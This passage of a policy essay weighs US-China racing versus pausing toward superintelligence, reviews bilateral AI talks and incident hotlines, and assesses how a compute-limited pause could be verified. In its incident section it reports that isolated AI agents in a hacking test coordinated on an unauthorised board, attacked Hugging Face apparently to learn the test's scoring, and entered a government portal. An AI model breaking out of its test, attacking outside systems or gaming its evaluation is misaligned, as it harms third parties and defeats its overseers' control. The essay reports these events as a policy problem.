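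Winning may not bring a decisive advantage either. If the loser catches up within months, as Chinese developers have done with earlier models, winning might be worth 3 instead of 10, and losing −1 instead of −5. In the worked example, the two sides would then do better by both racing than by both pausing only if the risk were below 1 per cent. Above 2.9 per cent, each would do better to pause if it trusted the other to pause too. People who think superintelligence would bring only a brief advantage should therefore be readier to stop than those who think the advantage would be decisive.

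Finally, the leader may be able to spend its lead on safety. That possibility is central to the argument for racing.

### The case for racing from a lead

If the United States would win a joint race 80 per cent of the time, racing looks better to it than in the evenly matched example. With the same values, it would prefer a joint race to a joint pause at any risk up to about 6.5 per cent. China would never prefer a joint race to a joint pause, because it would probably lose. At a 15 per cent risk, the United States would stop only if it were at least about 61 per cent confident that China would stop too, while China would need only 28 per cent confidence that the United States would stop.

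This assumes that nobody wins during a pause. In Roussel and colleagues' model, somebody still wins after both states pause, and the leader is more likely to. They therefore get nearly the opposite result, with the follower harder to persuade to pause. In their "subversion" case, a leader far ahead pauses while the follower races to overtake it. Beijing's interest in a pause would therefore depend heavily on whether the Americans would still be ahead when it ended.

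A supporter of racing could add that American developers would be more careful than Chinese ones, or at least could be. In the model of Armstrong and colleagues, a leader that is 0.8 ahead takes far more precautions than one that is 0.3 ahead. The United States could build its lead, then slow down near the most dangerous point and use the spare months to test its systems. It would lose that chance if it stopped earlier and China carried on. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher who favours racing, wrote in 2024 that hopes for an international safety treaty seemed "fanciful", as quoted in *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*.

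*Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) identifies three assumptions behind delaying regulation until the race is won: that moving faster produces a lasting lead, that safety rules slow developers enough to matter, and that arriving first adds more security than rushing removes. The first is doubtful because the American lead averages seven months, and the third is false if China soon steals the winning model.

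Even a country with a real lead may not be able to stop for many months without losing it. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) distinguishes the lag, which is how long ago the leader was where the follower is now, from the catch-up time, which is how long the leader could stop and still be ahead. A follower six months behind might need only three months to catch up if it could copy methods the leader had already worked out, but much longer if it depended on the leader's newest models.

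The United States also can't easily use its lead to gain time for safety work, because several competing companies hold that lead. If OpenAI slows down because China is seven months behind, Anthropic may overtake it within weeks. The government would have to make all the American developers slow down together. Many people who want to race also oppose the kind of regulation this would require.

The case for racing is strongest when the alternative is stopping alone. In the evenly matched example with equal risks, a state that is sure its rival will race always does better by racing too. But both states would do better with a joint pause than with a race if the risk is above 2.4 per cent. If one state leads and has an 80 per cent chance of winning, that threshold rises to 6.5 per cent for the leader. Someone who wants to race even if China would verifiably stop has to argue that the risk is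 very low or that the prize is enormous.

### The case for stopping

*The Manhattan Trap* (2025) argues that the assumptions used to justify a race to superintelligence are also reasons not to race. If superintelligence would let one country dominate the world, its rivals would have good reason to start a war to prevent that. Technology that powerful would also be disastrous if its makers lost control of it, and racing leaves them less time to learn how to keep control. The paper adds that even a successful American project would probably undermine the liberal democracy it was meant to defend. It concludes that informed, rational states would prefer mutual restraint and would race only if they expected others to.

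This argument works well against people who think both that winning would be decisive and that losing control is a serious danger. It is weaker against someone who believes only the first. A government could think that superintelligence would give it enormous power and that its engineers could control it. Its leaders might even welcome the concentration of power that the paper warns about.

*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) similarly warns that the United States could lose the race, provoke a conflict that might turn nuclear, or lose control of the AI. It adds that so far only Washington appears to be promoting the idea of a race to superintelligence. Beijing's published policies put more emphasis on using AI widely. If those policies reflect what Beijing wants, the United States could slow down at less risk, and racing might create the rival it fears. But a supporter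 of racing could answer that a country with no serious rival can build superintelligence carefully and doesn't need a pause. This argument works only if the danger is small when one country builds alone.

A government that favours a pause still has to worry about China cheating. Jervis argues that states cooperate more readily when they can survive being cheated. Opponents of a crash programme to build the hydrogen bomb thought America had enough margin of safety to survive a Soviet lead, while supporters thought such a lead would almost certainly mean catastrophe. America's advantage in chips would give it some margin today, particularly if the two countries began with a short pause and extended it only after both had complied. That margin would shrink if a small, hidden lead could quickly become decisive, and inspections would then have to catch cheating early.

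Washington could also make itself less vulnerable without waiting for an agreement. In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) recommend that the United States make its AI systems more resilient and prepare to counter a rival's AI-enabled weapons, rather than try to win the race or restrict it. This would make losing the race less damaging. In the assurance game at 15 per cent risk, cutting the loss from −5 to −1 lowers how confident a state must be that its rival will stop, from about 50 to 42 per cent. The help is modest because the danger of a catastrophe remains, but patching power grids and military networks would be worthwhile whether or not China agreed to stop.

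## What have Washington and Beijing agreed, and who wants a pause?

The United States and China have agreed to hold talks about AI and to warn each other about serious incidents. They have not agreed to limit AI development, and neither government has publicly proposed a pause.

### The record since 2024

American and Chinese officials held their first formal talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024, without reaching an agreement. That November, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping met in Lima and agreed that humans should keep control over any decision to use nuclear weapons. This required little of either country, since neither had announced any plan to let a machine decide.

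Trump and Xi's first meeting of 2026, held in Beijing in May, seems to have added little on AI. UDN's *中美人工智慧對話 登場* describes the September talks as the first AI dialogue between the two countries. This leaves out the earlier Geneva talks, but it suggests that the Beijing summit included no formal session on AI.

Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and China's vice-premier, He Lifeng, led the September talks in New York shortly before Xi's visit to Washington. They discussed AI during wider trade consultations, according to China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026). The Americans proposed a way for the two countries to notify each other of AI incidents that affected national security. The White House published the result late on 25 September, after the summit (Berkowitz, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, 2026).

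| Meeting | American account | Chinese account |
|---|---|---|
| Lima, November 2024 | Humans must control the decision to use nuclear weapons | The same |
| Washington, September 2026 | Talks on risks and benefits, with the next by November; a channel for incidents | Talks can continue; both sides can prevent misuse; AI must stay under human control |
| Shenzhen, November 2026 | Humans must be involved in major military decisions (Bessent, in a television interview) | Both sides should guard against safety risks; AI must stay under human control |

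On 10 November Bessent said he also expected the two countries to share good practice in testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). He wanted to "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems". It isn't clear how much the Americans could share, because the NSA's hacking benchmark is classified and the government's civilian testers have stopped publishing reports on particular models. But the Americans could explain how to stop an AI agent from escaping a test, which wouldn't reveal what any model can do.

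Trump and Xi met again on 19 November, during the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) summit in Shenzhen. The next day Bessent told CNBC that they had agreed to keep humans involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes. He also said in the interview that AI should not be autonomous for "major military actions" (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). The second statement is much narrower, because it might let a drone choose and attack a single truck by itself. Centrum.cz's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus* asks whether a commander would have to approve each strike or only the operation as a whole.

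No written statement from the talks mentions this understanding, according to VOA. The American, Chinese and Russian leaders did issue a joint statement on other subjects, including nuclear risk reduction, so they could agree on a text when they wanted one. Udinmwen (2026) points out in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither Washington nor Beijing has explained how the military understanding would work.

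Even a clear rule would leave a serious danger, because a human can approve an attack based on something false that a model wrote. According to War on the Rocks, a bogus AI-generated intelligence report brought the United States and China close to war in the spring of 2026, during the American operation against Iran.

### Did the November talks take place?

UDN reported the two sides had confirmed a session for 27 November. No other report seems to confirm that date, and neither government appears to have published an account of the session by early December. The talks may have happened quietly. Washington might also count the discussions in Shenzhen as part of the dialogue, since Bessent had said the leaders' meeting there would advance it.

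The public therefore doesn't know who attended, or whether any intelligence officials did. UDN reports that the two governments prepared the session through their trade negotiations, which suggests economic officials were still in charge. American intelligence agencies could influence the talks without attending, because Bessent sits on the Super Intelligence Force that Clayton chairs. Bessent would also need the NSA's help to judge a Chinese warning about hacking, since the Treasury has little expertise in AI.

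No public evidence yet shows that the incident channel works. On 17 November, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) noted that officials had not said who would staff it or what would happen after an alert. Two days later, Veja's *O pedido de Xi Jinping aos EUA* reported that the two sides still had to settle the details. Trump and Xi have another chance to do so at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December.

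### What a hotline can do

Diplomats call steps like these confidence-building measures. They are voluntary, are meant to reduce misunderstanding between rivals, and don't limit what either side can build. War on the Rocks points out that the September agreement has no means of enforcement or verification. If China hid an incident, the United States would have no remedy under the agreement, and might never find out.

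Such measures can still prevent a disaster. During the Cuban Missile Crisis of 1962, messages between Washington and Moscow took hours to arrive, so the two governments set up a direct line the following year. In June 1967, during Israel's war with its Arab neighbours, Israeli forces attacked an American spy ship, the USS *Liberty*. President Johnson used the line to tell Moscow that the American aircraft heading towards the ship were only going to investigate. Without that message, the Soviets might have thought the United States was joining the war.

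The Incidents at Sea Agreement of 1972 dealt with a more routine danger. American and Soviet ships had been harassing each other, and a collision could have started a fight. The two navies agreed not to aim their weapons at each other's ships in mock attacks, and their officers met every year to review complaints. The agreement didn't limit the size of either navy. It worked partly because it banned specific actions by captains, and the AI agreement has no comparable rules for developers or armed forces.

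A hotline also works only if both sides answer it. In February 2023, after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart. The two militaries now talk more often. Their crisis-communication group met in Washington in early November 2026, and officers discussed safety at sea in Shanghai later that month. But The Korea Times' *US is not pursuing 'strangulation of China', top Pentagon official says* (2026) reports that a planned memorandum on preventing accidents has moved slowly because American officials disagree about it. *Before the first AI crisis, Washington and Beijing need a habit* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026) argues for making such conversations routine before an AI emergency.

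### What would count as an incident?

The White House hasn't said how serious an incident must be before one government alerts the other. The break-in at Hugging Face, an American company that hosts AI models, shows why that threshold matters.

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its agents could hack. According to METR, a research group that investigated the case, about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised board. About 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face. METR concluded that they seemed to be trying mainly to find out how the test was scored.

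Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on 16 July, but OpenAI did not work out until 20 July that its own agents were probably responsible. Washington had no need to warn Beijing, because both companies were American. If the agents had broken into a Chinese company instead, Chinese investigators would have spent several days looking at a large and skilful attack from the United States, with good reason to suspect the NSA. A quick explanation from Washington might have stopped Beijing from retaliating.

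Washington couldn't have given that explanation until OpenAI understood what had happened and reported it. The channel between the governments therefore depends on each country requiring companies to report incidents quickly.

Beijing might not believe the explanation either, because a government could blame runaway agents for a break-in it had ordered. The Americans could support their account with records of what the agents did, but those records might also show Chinese hackers how the model breaks into networks.

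The two governments should probably start by defining an incident to report narrowly, as one in which an AI system acts outside its operator's control and enters or damages a computer in the other country. This could easily happen, since OpenAI's agents have already broken into an Australian government portal, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *'US opposes globalist regulation of AI'* (2026). A broader definition might include stolen model weights, but American officials would be unlikely to report a theft to the government they suspected of ordering it. Neither side would report its own deliberate hacking.

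### What the two governments want instead

In Shenzhen, Trump told the APEC leaders that AI was "almost completely good" but had "some bad elements" that needed careful management. He said he would not allow any "globalist regulation" to control or stifle it. His main reason is that international rules could hold the United States back in its race with China. Bessent adds that an American lead is the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models that hackers are already using. A lead helps American defenders find flaws first, but it wouldn't have stopped OpenAI's agents from attacking Hugging Face.

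Chinese officials sound more cautious, but they haven't asked for a pause either. On 28 September, foreign ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun said that China was willing to continue the dialogue but wanted the United Nations to be the main channel for governing AI (Xinhua, *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue*, 2026). In November, after the United States and nine other countries signed a declaration on AI, his colleague Mao Ning objected to closed, exclusive groups (Jiemian, *外交部：各方应携手促进人工智能发展和治理，不应当搞封闭排他小圈子*, 2026). China would have more influence at the UN than in a group that Washington leads.

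Xi's demand that AI stay under human control could support a limit on superintelligence, in the researchers' sense, if nobody knew how to control it. But the demand commits him to very little, and "human control" might partly mean control by the Communist Party. War on the Rocks notes that Chinese leaders see AI as a possible threat to the party's security as well as the country's.

Several prominent Chinese experts oppose slowing AI development. At a forum in Hong Kong in early December, Gao Wen, a member of China's national AI advisory committee, said that development mattered more than anything else. He would restrict only systems that might exceed their design limits or change their own goals. Gong Ke, who runs a Chinese institute for AI strategy, argued that scientific evidence and the market should set the pace, not powerful people with their own interests. He favours something like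 the rules for civil aviation, with safety standards and compulsory incident reports. DonanımHaber reported these remarks in *Çinli uzmanlar, OpenAI ve Anthropic'in yapay zekâyı yavaşlatma çağrısına karşı çıktı*.

### Who wants to slow down?

Gong was answering American executives, who mostly want slower development rather than a halt. Dario Amodei of Anthropic wrote in his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published on 12 September, that AI was starting to help build its successors across the industry. He proposed placing outside evaluators inside the laboratories, coordinating the pace of development among companies and then cooperating internationally. Anthropic committed to the first step without waiting for others.

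Sam Altman agreed that the industry needed to pace itself and promised that OpenAI would also accept outside evaluators. Elon Musk, who owns xAI, wrote that "Dario is right". Mark Zuckerberg implied that an industry-wide slowdown was unnecessary, pointing out that Meta had delayed one of its own models over safety and security concerns. Amodei and Altman called for more caution again on 30 November.

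Gong's suspicion of these executives is reasonable, because leading companies can benefit from rules that hold back their competitors. But those companies would also lose sales and investment in a slowdown. A fair test of the executives' sincerity is whether they accept outside evaluators, who burden their own company without restricting its rivals.

Employees of AI companies have also addressed the question in an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier". Their concern is worth taking seriously because employees can see problems that outsiders can't, and those who own shares in their companies have a financial reason to keep quiet. However, the signatories may not be typical of their colleagues.

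Alexandr Wang, now Meta's chief AI officer, wrote on 22 November that he found it hard to imagine humanity keeping control of a superintelligence a thousand times more capable than people. He called on researchers to leave the "default path", which need not mean pausing.

Yassamin Ansari, a Democratic congresswoman, went much further when she shared Wang's essay, urging Congress to pause advanced AI development and ban superintelligence. She said this couldn't wait until 2027 and argued that the people who build these systems had already given lawmakers enough warnings. The bill from Bernie Sanders and Greg Casar would also impose a ban.

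### Would a pause favour China, or leave safety no better?

A long halt by the United States alone would favour China. A joint pause would keep the Americans ahead for as long as both countries complied, which gives Beijing a reason to refuse. The Americans' main worries are that China might cheat and that it could use the time to build up its chip industry. The American lead in computing power would probably shrink during a pause, by an amount that would depend on how long the pause lasted and whether the chip controls stayed in place.

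A pause might also do little for safety. It would stop companies from training more capable models, but the agents that attacked Hugging Face already existed. Researchers may need to study newer models to find out how they fail. If companies kept buying chips during the pause, their models could improve suddenly when it ended, leaving the world less time to adjust.

These are good objections to a pause that ends on a fixed date, but they are weaker against one in which companies use the time to improve their tests and their control over agents, and resume only after showing that both work. A slowdown could help in the same way, with less disruption, if the companies did the safety work.

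Gao's position is closer to this than it sounds. He would restrict systems that might exceed their design limits, as OpenAI's agents roughly did when they left their test to attack another company. If developers had to show, before continuing, that a new model wouldn't do the same, some would have to stop for a while. Chinese and American officials could discuss that requirement without either side endorsing a general pause.

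## Could a pause be verified, and by whom?

If Washington and Beijing are in an assurance game, verification (checking whether the other side is keeping its promise) could give each enough confidence to stop. The promise would have to cover things that outsiders can measure.

### What a pause would limit

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), contains a full draft treaty. MIRI wants to halt the development of superintelligence until researchers know how to make it safe. The draft measures training by the number of arithmetic operations it takes, and computing power in units of one H100, an Nvidia chip that can perform nearly 10¹⁵ operations a second.

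| What the pause limits | Rule in the MIRI draft | How the other side could check |
|---|---|---|
| Training | No run above 10²⁴ operations; inspectors must approve any run above 10²² | Devices and inspectors inside data centres |
| Chips | Countries register every cluster more powerful than 16 H100s | Factory records, serial numbers, counts |
| Data centres | Registered clusters stay in declared, monitored buildings | Satellites, power use, visits |
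| Research | No work that makes general AI much more capable or much cheaper to train | Interviews, whistleblowers, spying |
| Deployment | Existing models may keep running | Devices that distinguish running a model from training one |

The training limit proposed by Scher and colleagues is far below today's frontier. DeepSeek-V3, released in December 2024, took about 3 × 10²⁴ operations to train. They would rather limit what models can do, but nobody can reliably predict this before training, so they count operations instead. Their halt could last for decades. Amodei and Altman have asked for much less. A pause that froze training near today's frontier would be easier to check than one with a lower limit, since a forbidden run would need far more chips.

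A limit on computation alone wouldn't work for long. According to an estimate used by Scher and colleagues, better methods cut the operations needed for a given level of ability by a factor of three each year. The draft therefore restricts research too, which is much harder to observe than a building. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) says verification is easier because researchers need computing power to test their ideas and few people can advance frontier AI. But it also predicts that AI will automate research, which would leave fewer people for inspectors to question.

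Deployment has become a bigger problem for a pause since MIRI published its draft. In 2025, it was not obvious that running existing models could speed up the development of superintelligence. If Amodei is right that AI now helps to build its successors, a pause would also have to limit how companies use the models they already have, and monitors would need to know what those models were doing.

### Two training runs

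Suppose a chip can perform 10¹⁵ operations a second and training uses 40 per cent of that. Each chip, with its share of the cooling and other equipment, draws 1.4 kilowatts. A run of 5 × 10²⁶ operations on 100,000 chips would then take:

5 × 10²⁶ ÷ (100,000 × 0.4 × 10¹⁵) = 12.5 million seconds, or about 145 days

| | Large run | Small run |
|---|---|---|
| Chips | 100,000 | 1,000 |
| Total operations | 5 × 10²⁶ | 10²⁴ |
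| Time | 145 days | 29 days |
| Power | 140 megawatts | 1.4 megawatts |

The large run uses as much electricity as more than 100,000 American homes, while the small one could be mistaken for a hospital or an office block. Scher and colleagues think that 100,000 chips in one place are hard to hide and that intelligence agencies could probably find 10,000. They are unsure whether agencies could find 1,000, and expect that fewer than 100 could be quite difficult to find.

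The 100,000 chips in the example would reach MIRI's limit of 10²⁴ operations in about seven hours, and a satellite couldn't distinguish this from the computing they do on any other day.

Better methods would also reduce the number of operations needed to train a model as capable as the one from the large run. If they kept cutting that number by a factor of three a year, it would fall to about 2 × 10²⁴ after five years. A thousand chips could do that many operations in 60 days, using 1.4 megawatts of power.

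### Watching from outside

Satellites can spot a large data centre's buildings, cooling equipment and power lines, and infrared images show how much heat it gives off. Electricity records also help, if the country being monitored shares them or an intelligence agency steals them. States already watch each other in these ways, so these methods could be used now and would expose few new secrets.

A state could evade satellite monitoring by building a data centre underground, housing it in a factory that already uses a lot of power, or splitting a training run among many small sites. *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a RAND-led working paper (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), therefore treats satellite images only as a supplement to stronger methods. It adds that hiding a data centre requires builders and suppliers, who might disclose it.

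### Counting the chips

Advanced AI chips depend on a few companies. Nvidia designs most of them, TSMC in Taiwan makes about 90 per cent of the most advanced processors, and the Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the machines that print the finest circuits. Inspectors could follow each new chip from the factory to a data centre, if those companies' governments agreed. Taiwan would need a special arrangement because Beijing claims the island. Scher and colleagues point out that Taiwan already accepts nuclear inspections without belonging to the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

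Chips that companies have already bought are harder to track. The MIRI draft would give each country 120 days to register its clusters, with locations and serial numbers where available, and would require 14 days' notice before anyone moved a chip. Even a broken chip would stay on the register until inspectors had overseen its destruction.

A country could still leave chips off the register, smuggle them in or make them in a secret factory. Baker and colleagues cite an estimate that Nvidia shipped at least 1.5 million H100s in 2024. A thousand hidden chips would be less than 0.1 per cent of that, so an almost complete register could omit enough chips for the small run.

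The register would also show a rival how much computing power a country had and where it was. Scher and colleagues consider it an advantage that chips in declared buildings are easier to disable if a country cheats, but the country that owns the chips may see the register as a list of targets.

### Going inside

Inspectors can count the chips in a declared building, check their serial numbers and look for rooms missing from the plans. They can't visit a site that nobody has found, and a country that was cheating could delay them at the gate. Under the INF treaty of 1987, which banned American and Soviet medium-range missiles, inspectors could monitor designated factories for 13 years. From outside, they weighed vehicles large enough to carry a missile and x-rayed some of them. But a country could send a trained model out over a cable, so inspectors of AI sites would have to enter the building,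 where they might see military work or trade secrets.

Inspection needs little new technology, but neither country's law gives outsiders continuing access to a laboratory during training. Chinese regulators can examine the training data and algorithms behind public AI services, according to *Why China's answer to frontier AI risk looks different from America's* in The Indian Express. In the United States, companies' promises to accept outside evaluators are voluntary.

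Between visits, devices could show what the chips were computing. The operator would declare which code it had run, on which data and with what result. A verifier would rerun random samples of that work on a computer both sides trusted, and use power meters to estimate the site's total computing. If the declared work didn't add up to that total, the operator might be hiding a run.

Such estimates have a margin of error. If the meters couldn't account for 1 per cent of a 100,000-chip data centre, its operator could divert the equivalent of 1,000 chips, enough for the small run. Security features built into the chips could be more precise, but the verifier would have to trust the chipmaker. A simpler option is to connect the chips with slow cables. This would hinder training more than running a finished model, because training requires the chips to exchange much more data, at least with the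 methods of 2025.

These devices come closest to a company's most valuable secrets. A tap on the cables is useful only if the data is unencrypted or the operator shares the key, and either makes the model easier to steal. *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025) proposes using narrow-purpose hardware and a data centre that both countries have checked to analyse the records without revealing them. Scher and colleagues think monitoring chips that could resist tampering by a state may be two to five years away. Until then, their draft would have operators switch off any chips that inspectors couldn't adequately check.

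### Asking the people

OpenAI's paper on GPT-4 named 287 contributors, and Google's paper on Gemini named 1,254. Each of them might tell an inspector about a forbidden project, or contradict a colleague in an interview. These conversations can reveal violations that sensors would miss, including banned research. They need no new technology, and the two governments could limit the questions to protect trade secrets.

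A government could evade this method by using a small, loyal and closely watched team, which would be easier to assemble if AI wrote more of the code. Few people in China would risk informing on the state, and American intelligence employees who inform have weak protection. The MIRI draft would also let officials track where former AI researchers work, a heavy burden on people who may have done nothing wrong.

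### Spies as inspectors

Arms control treaties call a state's own satellites, signals interception and other remote collection its national technical means. In the SALT I agreements of 1972, the United States and the Soviet Union promised not to interfere with each other's. That promise was fairly easy to make when satellites were used to count missile silos, but much of the evidence about AI would come from informants and hacked computers. The MIRI draft includes hacking among national technical means, but Beijing would hardly leave the NSA a way into a Chinese data centre, because the agency could also use it to steal a model or sabotage the work.

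Intelligence agencies can already look for every kind of violation without the rival's consent. Baker and colleagues note that the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear sites, has often learned of violations from national intelligence agencies. But counterintelligence can defeat intelligence collection, nobody knows how well it would work for AI, and other countries can't easily check what an agency claims to have found.

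An agency might have good evidence and be unable to show it. If an informant in a Chinese laboratory reported a secret training run, giving Beijing the proof could get him killed. An agency might also slant its findings. A pause would deprive the NSA of better hacking models, so it would have a reason to treat ambiguous evidence as proof of cheating, much as Air Force officers did during the missile gap. If the president was proud of the agreement, analysts might instead feel pressure to overlook a violation.

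If the pause were a treaty, two-thirds of the senators voting would have to approve it. Before the Senate approved the INF treaty in 1988, its intelligence committee examined whether the agencies could monitor it. For AI, the committee should make the agencies state in advance the smallest hidden run they expect to detect and how soon, so that it is harder for them to raise the standard later. The committee should also see the raw evidence behind any accusation. A president could avoid the Senate's vote with a non-binding deal, like the one that created the incident channel.

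### Would the agencies' own projects count?

A pause that exempted secret government projects would be nearly worthless, because each side would suspect the other of moving its best researchers into one. MIRI's draft covers both governments and companies. It would allow more automated monitoring and fewer visits by foreigners at the most sensitive data centres. Scher and colleagues admit that different rules for different sites could look unfair.

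If the NSA wanted to train a copy of Mythos further for hacking, the draft treaty would require on-site American and Chinese inspectors to approve any run above 10²² operations, about seven hours' work for 1,000 chips. The treaty's technical staff would also see the code and data. The draft would ban any run above 10²³ operations. The NSA would almost certainly refuse to show Chinese officials how it trains a hacking model, so it would have to keep its runs small or win an exemption. If it won one, Beijing would demand the same exemption for its own agencies.

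Congress could require the intelligence community's inspector general to check agencies' purchases and electricity bills each year and certify that none has an undeclared cluster. That would give legislators some protection against a project hidden from both them and China. China has no independent body that could give Americans the same assurance.

### Who should judge the evidence?

The MIRI draft puts a joint technical body under a council of two members, the United States and China. Either country can veto the body's decisions, and the council can act only if both agree. Because the council must approve surprise inspections, each country might be able to block one on its own soil. The Chemical Weapons Convention has a better rule, under which a surprise inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of its council votes to stop it. With that rule, a council of two could stop an inspection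 only if both countries objected.

Shared data can help even when the two sides disagree about what happened. In 1974 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to limit underground nuclear tests to 150 kilotons, and the Reagan administration later said the Soviets had probably broken the limit. American estimates relied on experience in Nevada, but the rock under the main Soviet site carried shock waves better, so Soviet tests looked bigger than they were. In 1988 each country let the other's scientists measure an explosion at its own test site. The results supported the lower estimates, and the treaty came into force in 1990. In an AI version, each country would carry out a training run of known size while the other's sensors measured it.

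Inspectors from other countries would have less reason to favour either side, and they can expose false claims. In March 2003 the IAEA found that documents supposedly showing that Iraq had tried to buy uranium from Niger were forgeries, though the United States still invaded within two weeks. Spies can also hide among inspectors. In 1999 American officials acknowledged that their agencies had used UN weapons inspections to spy on Iraq.

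For AI, the best arrangement is probably a joint technical staff, including some members from other countries, that collects the same measurements in both the US and China. Each government would still decide what the measurements meant. If an intelligence agency learned of a suspicious site from an informant, it could request an inspection without naming the informant, and both sides could examine what the inspectors found.

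### Would they catch cheating in time?

In early 1963 Khrushchev offered three inspections a year to enforce a ban on all nuclear tests, and the United States asked for seven. Inspections were needed because instruments couldn't always distinguish an underground test from an earthquake, but inspectors might also spy. The treaty that the two countries signed later that year left out underground tests.

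In *Proving the Negative*, Daley (2026) expects a similar but worse dispute over AI. A country that fears spying restricts what inspectors can see, which leaves more doubt about whether it is complying. Opponents of the agreement use that doubt to demand stricter checks, which increase the fear of spying. Better AI worsens the problem because it can extract secrets from records that looked harmless when a country handed them over. A country that expects its lead to be decisive also has little reason to accept any monitoring.

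War on the Rocks adds that the great powers have little appetite for arms control. New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian strategic nuclear weapons, expired in February 2026. Governments are also reluctant to limit a technology whose military value they don't yet understand.

Daley replies that verification has to reveal cheating that matters while the other side can still respond, not prove that nobody is cheating. In the worked example, 1,000 hidden chips would need about 40 years to complete the large run with today's methods. Ten thousand would need four years, and intelligence agencies could probably find them. For a pause near today's frontier, small hidden clusters would therefore be a minor danger at first. A declared data centre that secretly trained a model would be a much bigger danger, but the large run takes 145 days, so inspectors checking the site monthly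 would have several chances to notice.

This reply is weaker for a long pause, because a thousand chips might be enough after five years of improvements in methods. It is also weaker if companies can make existing models much more capable without a large training run, for example by letting them reason for longer. A pause of a year or two on the largest runs looks verifiable if both countries admit inspectors. A pause of decades would also require the two governments to verify a ban on research, and nobody has shown that they could do this reliably.

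Governments would need to test the methods before relying on them. A scientific group spent two decades testing ways to detect nuclear explosions, and the 1996 treaty banning all nuclear tests included many of its ideas. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification* (2023) concludes that the foreseeable problems with AI could become as manageable as those of nuclear arms control, but only after substantial preparation. *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026), a paper with Chinese and Western authors, also calls for further research and testing. Washington and Beijing could start with a trial at one commercial data centre in each country, before either decides whether it wants a pause.
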